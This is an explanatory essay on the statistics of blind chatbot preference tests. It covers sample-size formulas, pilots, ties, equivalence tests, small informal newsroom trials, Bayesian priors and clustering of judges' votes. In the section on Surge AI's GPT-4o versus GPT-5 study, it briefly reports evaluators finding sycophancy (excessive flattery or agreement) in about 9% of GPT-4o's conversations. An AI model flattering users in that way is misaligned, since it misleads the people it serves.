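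If the true win rate is 60%, the sequential test takes roughly 150 comparisons on average, though by chance it could take far longer. A test of fixed size needs 196 comparisons for 80% power. The multipliers 1.2 and 0.8 are ideal for a 60% win rate, but a tester wouldn't know the rate in advance, so the actual method adjusts them as votes come in.

The method also uses an AI model to predict which prompts will produce a confident preference. It uses those prompts more often, then reweights the votes so that the selection doesn't distort the win rate. Selecting prompts this way helps only if preferences vary from prompt to prompt and the AI model can predict how, so it doesn't contradict Lee's result for the diffuse case. The method also uses a sorting procedure to avoid comparing every pair of models, but this doesn't help someone testing only two.

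Wei and colleagues propose a simpler way to stop early. The tester plans three checks in advance, declares a winner if the p-value at any check is below 0.0221, and stops without one if it is above 0.5. The stricter threshold makes up for the extra chances to find a false winner. In simulations, this method used about 990 judgments to match the average power of a fixed test with 1,200.

### Should a pilot decide the size of the test?

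The formula requires a margin, but the tester doesn't know the true one. Lee advises running a small pilot trial of 30 to 100 decisive comparisons and putting its margin into the formula. In Lee's example, one model wins 56% of 50 comparisons. The margin is 6 points, so the full test would need about 731 comparisons for 90% power.

A pilot of 50 comparisons can't support such a precise plan. The 95% interval for 28 wins in 50 is about 42% to 70%. If the true rate is at the top of that range, 67 comparisons would be enough. If it is 50%, there is no preference to detect, and if it is below 50%, the other model is ahead. Two equally preferred models would produce a split at least as uneven as 28 to 22 about 48% of the time.

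A 50-comparison pilot can badly mislead the plan for a full test. If the true win rate really is 56%, nearly a quarter of such pilots would show a tie or put the other model ahead. About one in six would show a win rate of at least 64%, and a tester who got exactly 64% would plan a full test of only 134 comparisons. That test would have little more than a one-in-four chance of detecting the preference.

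Medical researchers have the same problem with pilot trials of treatments. *A tutorial on pilot studies* warns that treatment effects estimated from small pilots can mislead sample-size calculations. Sim (2019), in *Should treatment effects be estimated in pilot and feasibility studies?*, argues that the sample size should be based on the smallest difference that would matter in practice, which researchers have to judge because a pilot can't measure it.

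The number of comparisons needed depends on the smallest win rate that would change the decision. Someone who already pays for chatbot A, and would have to move saved chats and learn new habits, might switch to chatbot B only if it wins at least 60% of comparisons. Detecting a 60% win rate with 80% power takes 196 decisive comparisons. A company choosing the default model for millions of users might care about a 52% win rate, which takes about 4,900. With only 800, the company would probably miss a preference if the true win rate were much below 55%.

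Lee presents pilots mainly as a way to screen out hopeless tests, which they can partly do. If one model wins 40 of 50 comparisons, the confidence interval for its win rate runs from 69% to 91%, and even a 69% win rate would take only about 75 comparisons to detect. A pilot can also show how long each comparison takes, whether the prompts make sense to judges, and how often judges call a tie.

### A "clear preference" of 48% to 43%

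Surge AI's blind test of GPT-4o and GPT-5 was much larger than most, with 490 paid evaluators and 850 conversations. The conversations were on personal subjects such as sensitive life advice and venting, and none involved science or advanced reasoning. Evaluators preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, and 9% were ties. Surge AI wrote in the body of its report that evaluators "slightly preferred" GPT-4o, but called the result "a clear preference" in its conclusion.

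A sign test can check whether a preference is reliable by counting which model won each comparison, ignoring how strong the preference was. Of 850 conversations, GPT-4o won 48% (408) and the other model won 43% (about 366), which makes 774 decisive comparisons. If people liked the models equally, each would be expected to win 387, and GPT-4o won 21 more than that. The standard error of the count is half the square root of 774, or 13.9, so GPT-4o was 1.51 standard errors above an even split. The two-sided p-value is about 0.13.

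Surge AI published rounded percentages, so the true counts could differ slightly, but no counts that fit the published figures give a p-value below 0.05. The p-value ranges from 0.07, if the counts were 412 to 362 in GPT-4o's favor, to 0.21, if they were 404 to 369.

GPT-4o won 52.7% of decisive comparisons, with a 95% interval from 49.2% to 56.2%. It may well be the more popular model for such conversations, but the data are consistent with both a true rate of 55% and a small lead for GPT-5. The interval assumes that the 774 verdicts are independent, although some evaluators must have judged more than one conversation.

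With 774 decisive comparisons, the test had close to 80% power to detect a win rate of 55%, but less than 40% power to detect 53%. The evaluators spent 750 hours, or 53 minutes per conversation, partly because they also assessed each model's personality in detail. At that pace, detecting a 52% win rate with 80% power would take more than 4,300 hours.

The study has stronger evidence that the models' personalities differ than it has about which model people preferred. Evaluators noted sycophancy, meaning excessive flattery or agreement, in 9% of GPT-4o's conversations (about 77) and 2% of GPT-5's (about 17). That difference is far too large to put down to chance.

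### What ties do to the count

Ties use up comparisons without favoring either model. If a tester needs 785 decisive comparisons and expects judges to call a tie 20% of the time, the test needs 785 / 0.8, or about 980, comparisons in all. Ties are also more common when the models are closely matched, which is when a test needs the most decisive votes. In Lee's Arena data, the median tie rate was 11.4% across all well-sampled pairs and 21.1% among the nearly tied pairs.

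Counting each tie as half a win for both models doesn't change the total number of comparisons needed. With 20% ties, a 55% win rate in decisive comparisons becomes an average score of 54%, which reduces the margin over 50%. But scores also vary less when some are half-points, and the two effects cancel, so the test still needs about 980 comparisons. Lee reports that half-points considerably increase the number needed, apparently because the calculation used the smaller margin without allowing for the lower variation.

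The sign test gives the same p-value however many ties there are, but the number of ties can greatly change what the result means in practice. In a 408 to 366 result with 76 ties, most judges had a preference, and they split almost evenly. With 7,600 ties, the same split would mean that judges could rarely tell the replies apart, and a buyer could choose on price.

The definition of a tie can also affect the result. Surge AI describes a seven-point scale with "about the same" in the middle, but its appendix lists eight options, two of which begin with "Unsure" and then lean toward one model. If the 9% of ties came from those two options, counting them as votes for the model they lean toward would change the totals, possibly by enough to move the p-value across 0.05.

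### Finding no clear winner doesn't show a tie

Surge AI's p-value doesn't show that people like GPT-4o and GPT-5 equally. In *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) call this kind of misreading one of the most widespread in the scientific literature.

In 2018 a research team announced that its Chinese-to-English translation system had matched human translators, because judges' scores showed no significant difference between them. Wei and colleagues recount that later evaluations with other methods did find significant differences. *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (2019) re-examined the claim and calculated statistical power first, so that a non-significant result wouldn't just reflect a small sample.

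An equivalence test can provide evidence that any preference between two models is too small to matter, though no test can show that the true win rate is exactly 50%. The tester first decides what counts as too small, for example any win rate between 45% and 55%. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends setting these bounds before seeing the data.

Testers usually check for equivalence with two one-sided tests, one to rule out a true win rate of 55% or more and the other to rule out 45% or less. If both succeed at the 5% level, the tester can call the models equivalent within those bounds. An easier way to get the same answer is to calculate a 90% confidence interval and check that all of it lies between 45% and 55%. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side.

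The 90% interval for Surge AI's result runs from 49.8% to 55.7%. Because it extends past 55%, the upper equivalence bound, the study doesn't show equivalence. It doesn't show a preference either (p = 0.13), so the result is inconclusive. The same data would show equivalence with bounds of 40% and 60%, so a report has to state its bounds and the reason for them.

A result can also pass both kinds of test. If one model wins 5,150 of 10,000 decisive comparisons, the p-value is about 0.003 and the 90% interval runs from 50.7% to 52.3%. The preference is almost certainly real but too small to matter to most buyers.

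Whether two models count as equivalent can depend heavily on how large a difference is treated as negligible. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared ratings of a small model and GPT-4o mini on a five-point scale and set this limit at 0.25 points. The 90% interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 0.229, so the models passed the equivalence test, but they would not have passed with a limit of 0.2.

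Showing equivalence takes at least as much data as finding a difference. If people like two chatbots equally, the formula in Zarathu's sample-size calculator gives about 860 decisive comparisons for an 80% chance of confirming that the win rate is between 45% and 55%. If one chatbot's true win rate is 52%, the number rises to about 1,700, because 52% is only 3 points from the upper bound.

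## What can five, ten or twenty comparisons show?

Ten comparisons will usually detect a preference only if people choose the same chatbot about 90% of the time. Many published tests are even smaller. The consumer technology site Tom's Guide often announces a winner after five, seven or nine prompts. These are informal trials, meaning small tests that one person or newsroom runs without blinding, a fixed plan or a stated error range.

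### Seven prompts and one judge

In spring 2026 Amanda Caswell, the AI editor of Tom's Guide, gave ChatGPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 seven prompts on subjects such as probability, chemistry and logic. She designed some of them with help from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. She judged all the replies herself and knew which model had written each one. Claude won every round, and Caswell concluded in *7-0 wipeout* that ChatGPT "has some serious catching up to do."

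With so few comparisons, you can calculate the p-value exactly by counting the possible sequences of coin tosses. Seven tosses have 128 possible sequences, of which one is all heads and one is all tails. Two equally preferred models would therefore produce a 7–0 score, in either direction, 2 times in 128, for a p-value of 0.016. Another 14 sequences give a 6–1 score, so the p-value for 6–1 is 16/128, or 0.125.

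Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain why Claude won all seven rounds, but Caswell's own taste could explain much of the result. By her account, both chatbots answered correctly in at least four rounds, and she chose Claude for extras such as a general formula or a fuller explanation. Someone who wanted a quick answer might have preferred ChatGPT in several of those rounds.

At least one verdict also looks mistaken. Caswell asked how much the Earth's rotation period would change if everyone boarded a train heading east around the equator. ChatGPT answered 1.3 nanoseconds and Claude answered 1.03. She preferred Claude's answer because it used the formula for a solid sphere. But that formula assumes the Earth is equally dense throughout, and its core is much denser than its crust. With the Earth's measured moment of inertia (its resistance to a change in spin), the same calculation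 gives about 1.25 nanoseconds, closer to ChatGPT's answer. If ChatGPT had won that round, the score would have been 6–1 and no longer significant.

In a test this small, one verdict often decides whether the result is significant:

| Decisive comparisons | Closest score with p below 0.05 | Widest score that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | 5–0 (p = 0.063) |
| 7 | 7–0 (p = 0.016) | 6–1 (p = 0.125) |
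| 9 | 8–1 (p = 0.039) | 7–2 (p = 0.18) |
| 10 | 9–1 (p = 0.021) | 8–2 (p = 0.11) |
| 20 | 15–5 (p = 0.041) | 14–6 (p = 0.12) |

In a small trial, miscounting one round can change whether the result is statistically significant. In Tom's Guide's *I tested ChatGPT-5.2 vs Claude 4.6 Opus in 9 tough challenges*, Caswell gave Claude eight of the nine rounds, which is a significant result, but she wrote seven in her summary, which would not be.

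Five comparisons can't produce a significant result at the usual 5% level, because two equally preferred models would split 5–0 in one direction or the other one time in 16. In September 2026, Caswell compared the latest models in the Tom's Guide article *I tested ChatGPT-6 vs Claude Opus 5.5 with 5 everyday prompts*, whose headline added "it wasn't even close." The next day, in another Tom's Guide article, *ChatGPT-6 or Claude Opus 5.5?*, she wrote that choosing between them "isn't as simple as picking a model."

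Some of the verdicts rest on scores that could easily arise by chance. In Tom's Guide's *I tested ChatGPT-5.4 vs Claude Opus 4.6*, Claude Opus 4.6 beat ChatGPT-5.4 by five rounds to two, and Caswell called the $20-a-month Claude plan the smartest buy on the market. If the two models were equally preferred, one or the other would win by at least 5–2 in 45% of seven-round tests.

In Tom's Guide's *I tested ChatGPT against its legacy model with 9 prompts*, ChatGPT-5.1 beat GPT-4o by five rounds to four, an even closer result. The p-value is 1, because five to four is the closest score that nine decisive comparisons can produce. In four of the nine rounds, Caswell described the replies as nearly equal or the winner's edge as narrow or slight. ChatGPT-5.1 won two of those four, and reversing either would have made GPT-4o the overall winner. Caswell said she preferred GPT-4o both before and after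 the test.

The choice of prompts and judge may matter as much as chance. Soon after GPT-5 came out, it won all seven rounds in Tom's Guide's *GPT-5 vs GPT-4*, including one in which Caswell asked for comfort after losing a job. Yet many users complained that GPT-5 was cold. Caswell may have judged her seven pairs of replies well, but they couldn't show how millions of other people would react to it.

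### How often do ten comparisons mislead?

Ten comparisons can easily give the wrong answer even when the judges are blind, the prompts are sensible and each verdict is independent. If two models are equally preferred, the score will still be 7–3 or wider 34% of the time, which would look like a fairly clear win for one of them.

The next table shows what happens when people really do prefer model A:

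| A's true win rate | A wins the majority | 5–5 | B wins the majority | p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38% | 25% | 38% | 2% |
| 55% | 50% | 23% | 26% | 3% |
| 60% | 63% | 20% | 17% | 5% |
| 70% | 85% | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| 80% | 97% | 3% | Under 1% | 38% |
| 90% | Over 99% | Under 1% | Under 1% | 74% |

If A's true win rate is 60%, A ties or loses 37% of ten-comparison tests, and only about 5% of the tests reach significance. With 20 comparisons, about 13% of tests reach significance, and B still wins the majority in about 13%.

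Errors accumulate in a knockout tournament. Tom's Guide runs one called AI Madness, in which eight chatbots compete for a title. The 2026 edition opened with a five-prompt match (*I tested ChatGPT vs. Perplexity with the same 5 prompts*, 2026) and closed with a seven-prompt final (*ChatGPT vs. Claude*, 2026). Suppose one of the eight chatbots has a 60% chance of winning each prompt against any rival. It wins a five-prompt match 68% of the time and a seven-prompt match 71% of the time. It has to win three matches in a row to take the title, so the best chatbot wins only about a third of tournaments, compared with one in eight by chance.

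Adding judges doesn't help much if the number of prompts stays small. *We Blind-Tested ChatGPT vs Claude vs Gemini*, from the newsletter aiblewmymind (2026), reports a better-designed trial than most. The organizers removed the names, shuffled the order and asked readers to vote for the best of three replies to each of eight prompts. In the first round 134 people voted, and in the last 111 did. Claude won four rounds and ChatGPT one. With that many voters, the organizers could be fairly sure which reply their readers liked best in a lopsided round. But if the three chatbots were equally likely to win each round, at least one would win four or more of the eight about 74% of the time.

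### Why significant results from small tests exaggerate

A test of ten comparisons reaches significance only if the score is 9–1 or 10–0. If A's true win rate is 60%, every significant result will therefore either overstate it as 90% or more, or wrongly favor B. About one in 29 significant results will favor B. On average, the winner's rate in a significant result will be about 41 points above 50%, although A's true rate is only 10 points above.

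The problem gets worse as the real preference gets weaker. At a true win rate of 55%, significant results overstate the margin about eightfold, and one in six favors the wrong chatbot. A tester who reports only the significant results will therefore publish only huge leads.

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call a significant result in the wrong direction a Type S (sign) error and one that exaggerates the effect a Type M (magnitude) error. They calculate that with 80% power, a significant result overstates the true effect by about 12% on average and almost never has the wrong sign. Exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below about 50%, and wrong signs when it falls below about 10%.

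A sample of a few thousand people can be small when the effect is tiny. A study of 2,972 people found that the most attractive parents had daughters 56% of the time, compared with 48% for everyone else (p = 0.015). Earlier research had found that most influences on the sex ratio shift it by about one percentage point or less. If attractiveness shifted it by a full point, a statistically significant result from a study of that size would overstate the effect about eight times on average and would point in the wrong direction 19% of the time.

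Gelman and Carlin describe a common misconception among researchers, that an effect must be strong if even a small study could detect it.

Their method has critics. In *More on my paper with John Carlin*, Gelman (2016) recommends the calculations to other people but says he wouldn't typically use them himself, because he doesn't want to summarize results by statistical significance at all. In *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, Lakens (2025) is surprised by this, since the original article had urged researchers to make these calculations both before and after collecting data. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that the calculations help neither to design a study nor to interpret one, and that researchers should test whether an effect exceeds the smallest size that matters.

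The two approaches seem to lead to different conclusions about a 9–1 score. Suppose a buyer would switch chatbots only for a win rate above 60%. A model with a true win rate of exactly 60% wins at least nine of ten comparisons in only 4.6% of tests, so a one-sided test at the usual 5% level supports a win rate above 60%, and the buyer should switch. But by Gelman and Carlin's reasoning, 9–1 may well exaggerate a much smaller lead.

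Both calculations are correct, but Gelman and Carlin's starts from an assumed true effect, which they say should come from outside the study. If most chatbots are nearly tied, a 9–1 score is more likely to be luck than a sign of a huge lead. A huge lead would be easy to believe if the test compared a leading model from 2026 with one from 2023. Ten votes can't show which case applies, so the reader needs other knowledge to decide.

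### How likely is it that the winner of a 7–3 test is really preferred?

The tester can include that knowledge by using Bayesian statistics. The tester starts with a prior, a description of how likely each possible win rate was before the test, and updates it with the votes. The result is a probability that people really prefer model A, which most readers want to know and a p-value doesn't provide.

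If the tester starts by treating every win rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then after a 7–3 score the probability that people really prefer the winner is about 89%. The p-value for the same score is 0.34, but that is the probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, if people had no preference.

The 89% depends heavily on the prior, which treats every win rate as equally likely. That implies an 80% chance, before any votes are seen, that one model beats the other more than 60% of the time, which is hard to believe of two leading chatbots.

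A more skeptical tester might use a Beta(50, 50) prior, a bell-shaped curve centered on an even split, with about 95% of its weight between 40% and 60%. This is equivalent to starting with the first prior and then seeing 98 votes split 49 to 49. The ten new votes bring the total to 56 to 52, and the probability that people really prefer the winner is only about 65%.

The choice of prior matters even more for the size of the lead. After a 7–3 score, the estimated win rate is 67% with the first prior and 52% with the skeptical one. The probability that the win rate exceeds 60% is about 70% with the first prior and about 4% with the skeptical one. Someone who would switch chatbots only for a win rate above 60% should therefore probably switch under the first prior but not under the skeptical one, even though the votes are the same.

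Even with a perfect score, the conclusion depends on the prior. After 7–0, the probability that people really prefer the winner is 99.6% with the first prior and about 75% with the second. These figures assume independent, unbiased verdicts, so they are probably too high for trials in which one person knew the names.

Neither prior is right for every pair of chatbots. In the older Arena votes that Lee analyzed, the better model won at least 82% of decisive votes in half of the pairs, so the skeptical prior would have been badly wrong about many of them. That prior seems more reasonable for two leading models in 2026. A tester who reports a Bayesian probability should state the prior and show how the probability changes with a different one.

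### What small trials are good for

Ten comparisons are often enough to detect a very strong preference. If the true win rate is 90%, they give a significant result about 74% of the time and almost always pick the right winner. A preference that strong is plausible when one chatbot has an obvious weakness, such as being unable to open a type of file the tester uses every day.

A single example can also prove that a chatbot is capable of a particular failure. In one round of *7-0 wipeout*, Caswell asked how many ways five people could sit in a row under several conditions. B had to be exactly two seats from C, D had to be immediately to the left of E, and C couldn't be next to A. No arrangement works. One person sits between B and C, and it can't be D or E, because those two have to sit together. It must be A, which puts A next to C. Claude correctly identified the puzzle as impossible, while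 ChatGPT gave two arrangements that broke the rules.

Anyone can check that result, and it doesn't depend on Caswell's taste or on a p-value. It proves that ChatGPT-5.5 could fail on such a puzzle, but it doesn't show how often it did or whether Claude would have succeeded on a second try. The absence of failures is weaker evidence, because a chatbot that fails a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance of getting through ten attempts without a mistake.

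Small trials make the most sense for people testing chatbots for themselves. If you mainly want help with a weekly sales report, ten old reports may represent your future prompts better than thousands of strangers' questions on Arena. The test also only has to reflect your own taste, so having a single judge is not a weakness. The replies still vary by chance from one attempt to the next.

Two informal trials can also disagree without either being wrong, because each is so narrow. AI Fire's *GPT-5.5 vs Opus 4.7* compared the same two models as *7-0 wipeout* on four coding tasks, including a landing page and a space shooter, and GPT-5.5 won most of them. Seven prompts and four tasks are too few to tell whether GPT-5.5 is better at building small programs and Claude is better at explaining science, or whether the results reflect the particular prompts and judges.

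A person who has to choose a chatbot today can reasonably use weak evidence. If one chatbot's true win rate is 60%, picking the winner of ten comparisons, and tossing a coin after a 5–5 score, selects that chatbot 73% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss alone. A wrong choice also does fairly little harm, since the other chatbot still gives the preferred reply 40% of the time. A journalist advising thousands of readers needs stronger evidence, because one unlucky test could lead all of them to choose the same wrong product.

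### Why people trust small samples

Even people with statistical training expect too much from small samples. In *Belief in the law of small numbers* (1982, reprinted from 1971), Tversky and Kahneman describe a question they gave people at meetings of mathematical psychologists and of the American Psychological Association. An experiment on 20 people has produced a significant result, 2.23 standard errors from zero. If the researcher now tests another ten people, what is the probability that this second group will give a significant result on its own in a one-sided test?

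The median estimate of the chance that the second experiment would be significant was 85%, but the real chance is slightly less than half. If the true effect is exactly as large as the first experiment suggested, halving the number of people divides the expected result, measured in standard errors, by the square root of two, to about 1.58. A one-sided test requires 1.645, so the second experiment will fall short a little more often than not. If the first experiment exaggerated the effect, as significant results from small studies often do, the chance is lower.

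Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that people expect even a small random sample to closely resemble its population. They jokingly called this belief the law of small numbers, after the law of large numbers, which applies only to large samples. Someone with this belief who sees a chatbot win 7–3 will expect it to win about seven of the next ten comparisons too. If its true win rate is 60%, it has only a 38% chance of winning seven or more.

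## How many independent observations do the votes contain?

The sample sizes given so far treat votes as independent tosses of the same coin. But one person's votes tend to be similar. For example, someone who dislikes long replies will keep voting against the wordier chatbot. Two hundred votes from ten people therefore carry less information than 200 votes from 200 people. Statisticians call this clustering, and it also occurs when many votes share a prompt or a saved reply.

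### What 200 votes are worth

If each person casts m votes, clustering multiplies the variance of the win rate (the square of its standard error) by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ, the Greek letter rho, is the correlation between two votes by the same person. Dividing the number of votes by this factor gives the effective sample size, which is how many independent votes would be equally precise. Suppose ten people cast 20 votes each and ρ is 0.1. The factor is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the 200 votes carry the information of about 69. With 200 independent votes, a test has 80% power to detect a margin of 10 points. With 69, the margin has to be 17 points.

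If ρ is 0, one person's votes are no more alike than votes from different people. If ρ is 1, each person always votes for the same chatbot, and ten people provide only ten observations. Even a ρ of 0.1 implies large differences in taste. When two chatbots are equally popular overall, personal win rates would then have a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, so roughly a third of people would choose one or the other at least 66% of the time.

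| People | Votes each | Effective sample size if ρ = 0.02 | If ρ = 0.1 | If ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 40 | 5 | 185 | 143 | 91 |
| 10 | 20 | 145 | 69 | 30 |
| 1 | 200 | 40 | 10 | 3 |

Collecting more votes from the same ten people soon adds little information. If ρ is 0.1, their votes provide at most as much information as 100 independent votes (10 / 0.1), however many they cast.

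A tester can estimate ρ from how much the judges' win rates differ. If ten judges cast 20 votes each and had identical tastes, chance alone would give their win rates a standard deviation of about 11 points. If the observed standard deviation is 19 points, the variance is 2.9 times what chance would produce, which makes ρ about 0.1. With only ten judges, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.46.

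The formula assumes that everyone casts the same number of votes, and an uneven split lowers the effective sample size further. Suppose one person casts 100 votes and 100 other people cast one each. With ρ at 0.1, those 200 votes are equivalent to about 34 independent votes. If the tester keeps ten of the first person's votes, chosen at random, the effective sample size rises to about 102, because that person no longer supplies half of the votes. Giving that person's votes less weight would have a similar effect.

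The effect of clustering varies widely between tests. Surge AI's 490 evaluators held 850 conversations, an average of 1.7 each. If they shared the work evenly and ρ was 0.1, the 774 decisive votes were equivalent to about 720 independent votes. Miller found a much larger effect in DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. Allowing for the shared passages made the standard error of a model's score about three times as large, so each question counted as about a ninth of an independent one.

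### Whose preference, and on which prompts?

The sample a tester needs depends on whose preferences she wants to measure. Suppose Maya judges 200 pairs of replies to her own prompts and picks chatbot A 60% of the time. The 95% interval for her personal win rate runs from about 53% to 67%, so she can be fairly confident that A suits her better. But if ρ is 0.1, her 200 votes give only about as much information about people in general as ten independent votes, and the interval for the average person runs from roughly 30% to 90%. To narrow that interval, she would need votes from many other people, preferably on their own prompts.

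To find out which chatbot writes better emails to landlords, a tester needs many different landlord problems. A thousand votes on the boiler email would show only which chatbot wrote that email better. The clustering formula applies here too, with m as the number of votes per prompt. If a test has eight prompts and the correlation within prompts is 0.1, its votes are worth at most 80 independent votes, however many people take part. Lee found negligible correlation within prompts in Arena's votes, but that may not hold for a test that gives everyone the same few prompts.

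A claim about "people in general" also needs a defined population. *PLURAL* (2026) reports a blind test of its own model against an unmodified "vanilla" one, with judges from India, Brazil and Japan. The estimated probability that a judge preferred the new model was 66% overall, 72% in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, where the result was not statistically significant. The overall figure therefore depends on the mix of countries, and more votes from these three would reveal little about a fourth. The researchers had planned to include Malaysia and Zimbabwe but couldn't recruit enough people there.

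### Allowing for judges and prompts together

In many tests the same judges see the same prompts, so each vote belongs to two clusters. Researchers usually handle this with a mixed-effects model, with random effects for judges and prompts. The model starts with overall odds that A beats B, then multiplies them by one factor for the judge and another for the prompt. It treats the judges and prompts as samples from larger populations and estimates how widely each set of factors varies. The resulting confidence interval accounts for the different judges and prompts that another test would have.

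*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports a test in which seven students of English or psychology compared short stories by GPT-5 and GPT-4o without knowing which model wrote which. Each student judged the same 20 pairs, giving 140 votes. When GPT-5 was set to reason at length, it won 88 of them (62.9%).

If the 140 votes were independent, the p-value would be about 0.003 and the 95% interval would run from 55% to 71%. With random effects for judges and story pairs, the interval runs from 45.7% to 80.8%. This includes 50%, so the study doesn't establish a preference for GPT-5. About 29 independent votes would give an interval that wide.

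The study fitted 18 of these models, one for each of six questions in each of three matchups. Judges varied more than story pairs in 12 of them. The median variance on the log-odds scale was 0.38 for judges and 0.28 for story pairs. In an otherwise even matchup, a judge one standard deviation more favorable to A than average would choose A about 65% of the time. With an average judge, A would win about 63% of the time on a story pair one standard deviation more favorable to it than average. If that favorable judge read that favorable pair, A would win 76% of the time.

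These variances also give a rough value for ρ, the judges' share of the total variance. In the model, the randomness of individual votes has a variance of 3.29, so ρ is 0.38 / (0.38 + 0.28 + 3.29), or about 0.1. The value in the earlier example is therefore realistic for at least one blind test, although seven judges are too few to measure ρ well.

An analysis that accounts for variation between prompts but not between judges can produce false findings. An earlier analysis of POPQUORN, a collection of human annotations, used random effects only for the annotated items. *Who and What?* (2026) repeated that analysis with random effects for the annotators as well, and all the significant effects disappeared.

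In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured the same problem by resampling real ratings to simulate comparisons between a good model and a slightly worse one. In one dataset, the same 123 people rated the safety of all 350 chatbot conversations. With 5,000 ratings, a method that ignored who gave each rating produced a p-value of 0.019 on one measure, while a method that tracked the raters across conversations produced 0.045.

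In another dataset, the same group of people rated all 20 social media comments in a batch. When the analysis accounted for these groups, the smallest number of ratings that gave a significant result rose from 500 to 2,500 on four of the eight measures. The raters scored toxicity rather than choosing between replies, but judges in preference tests often work through batches in the same way.

### Do judges agree with themselves?

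People don't always repeat their own choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two replies to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to stored facts about them and one without. Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier answers and preferred the same reply in 51 (68%). The questions and replies were identical, so the changes came from the participants. Some of these changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to the other reply, since the scale allowed that answer.

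People who had first called a reply "much better" chose it again in 34 of 46 comparisons (74%), and those who had called it "slightly better" did so in 17 of 29 (59%). Strong preferences are plausibly more stable, but a gap of that size could easily arise by chance in so few comparisons. The researchers nevertheless used only the "much better" votes to train and test their model for predicting preferences.

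*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found a similar level of consistency on a different task. Its judges rated the similarity of two replies on a five-point scale, and later rated 24 pairs again with the replies in reverse order. They gave the same overall rating in 16 cases. The average change across all 24 was a third of a point, so the other eight ratings must each have moved by only one point. A change that small matters little on a similarity scale, but in a preference test it can reverse the vote, as when a judge moves from slightly preferring A to slightly preferring B.

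### How noisy votes pull the win rate toward 50%

Suppose every judge has a settled preference in each comparison but votes for it only 80% of the time, because of haste, mood or a distracting detail. The judge would choose the same reply both times in 68% of repeated comparisons (0.8² + 0.2²), which happens to match the memory study.

Suppose the settled preference is for A in 60% of comparisons. A gets 80% of those votes and 20% of the rest, for a win rate of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 56%. Its margin over 50% shrinks from 10 points to 6, so detecting it with 80% power takes about 544 decisive comparisons instead of 196.

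If slips are equally likely in both directions, they shrink the margin without changing which model is ahead. The 56% is a correct estimate of how often A would win votes from such judges, but it understates how many people would prefer A if they thought carefully. A win rate near 50% can therefore mean that people's tastes are evenly divided, that many judges are guessing, or both.

### Do judges agree with each other?

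Judges who vote inconsistently also agree with each other less often. If two people have identical tastes but each votes against their own preference 20% of the time, they will agree in 68% of comparisons.

In *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 105 computer science researchers compared pairs of research ideas written by AI systems, without knowing which system had written which. For 3,888 of the pairs, at least two researchers judged the same pair, and their verdicts on overall quality agreed 56.8% of the time. Agreement by chance would have been below 50%, because they had four options: A, B, "tie" and "both bad."

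Chen and colleagues also report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61 for overall quality. This measure of agreement is 0 at the level expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. They counted a tie as half a vote for each side, so a tie and a win for A probably counted as a smaller disagreement than a win for A and a win for B. An alpha that high alongside 56.8% agreement suggests that the experts seldom picked opposite winners. Their disagreements also largely averaged out, since the ranking of the systems barely changed when Chen and colleagues repeatedly dropped half of the experts.

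The seven students who compared stories agreed much less. They had to choose one story, so random guessing would have produced 50% agreement. Their overall preferences agreed 51.9% of the time, with an alpha of 0.04. Ties can also change agreement rates a lot. According to *MindTailor* (2026), human judges in 2023 research by Zheng and colleagues agreed about 63% of the time with ties included and about 81% without them.

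Low agreement can mean that judges are guessing or that they have different tastes. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* argues that the students who judged its pairs had different tastes, and its strongest evidence is how much their choices differed. Over 60 pairs, one student chose the model trained to reason 36.7% of the time and another chose it 80% of the time. If every student had been equally likely to choose it, at the average rate of 55.2%, chance would rarely have put any student's rate more than 13 points from that average.

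The study also cites three pairs on which all seven students agreed, but this is weaker evidence. Seven coin tosses all match once in 64 attempts on average, so students who were guessing would all agree on about one of 60 pairs, and on three or more about 7% of the time. Asking the students to repeat some comparisons would have separated guessing from taste more directly, because a person with unusual but stable taste gives the same answer twice.

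### One saved reply is not the whole model

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently 18 models succeed at 544 short tasks that most people can do, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The tasks came in 136 groups of four close variants, and each model tried each task six times.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the tasks correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would get all four variants in a group right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from tasks that a model always got wrong, and the other half from tasks that it got right on only some tries.

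These tasks have correct answers, so the results don't directly measure how much preferences vary from one reply to the next. The variation may well be greater in a preference test, because two correct replies can still differ in tone, length and detail.

A tester who saves one reply from each model and shows the pair to 50 people learns which of those two replies people prefer, but gets only limited evidence about the models. If GPT-5 happened to write an unusually dull story, all 50 judges would see it. The story study used only one story per model for each premise, which the paper lists as a limitation. Generating new replies for each judge avoids this problem because an unlucky reply then affects only one vote.

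Researchers who test synthetic voices face the same difficulty. Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026) compared six speech systems, using eight voices from each, in *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*. When listeners chose which agent they would rather talk to, the standard deviation among voices from the same system was 73% of that among the systems. A researcher who tested one voice per system could therefore easily mistake a pleasant voice for a better system. Girard and colleagues used random effects for the listener, the voice, the individual recording and each listener's own opinion of each system.

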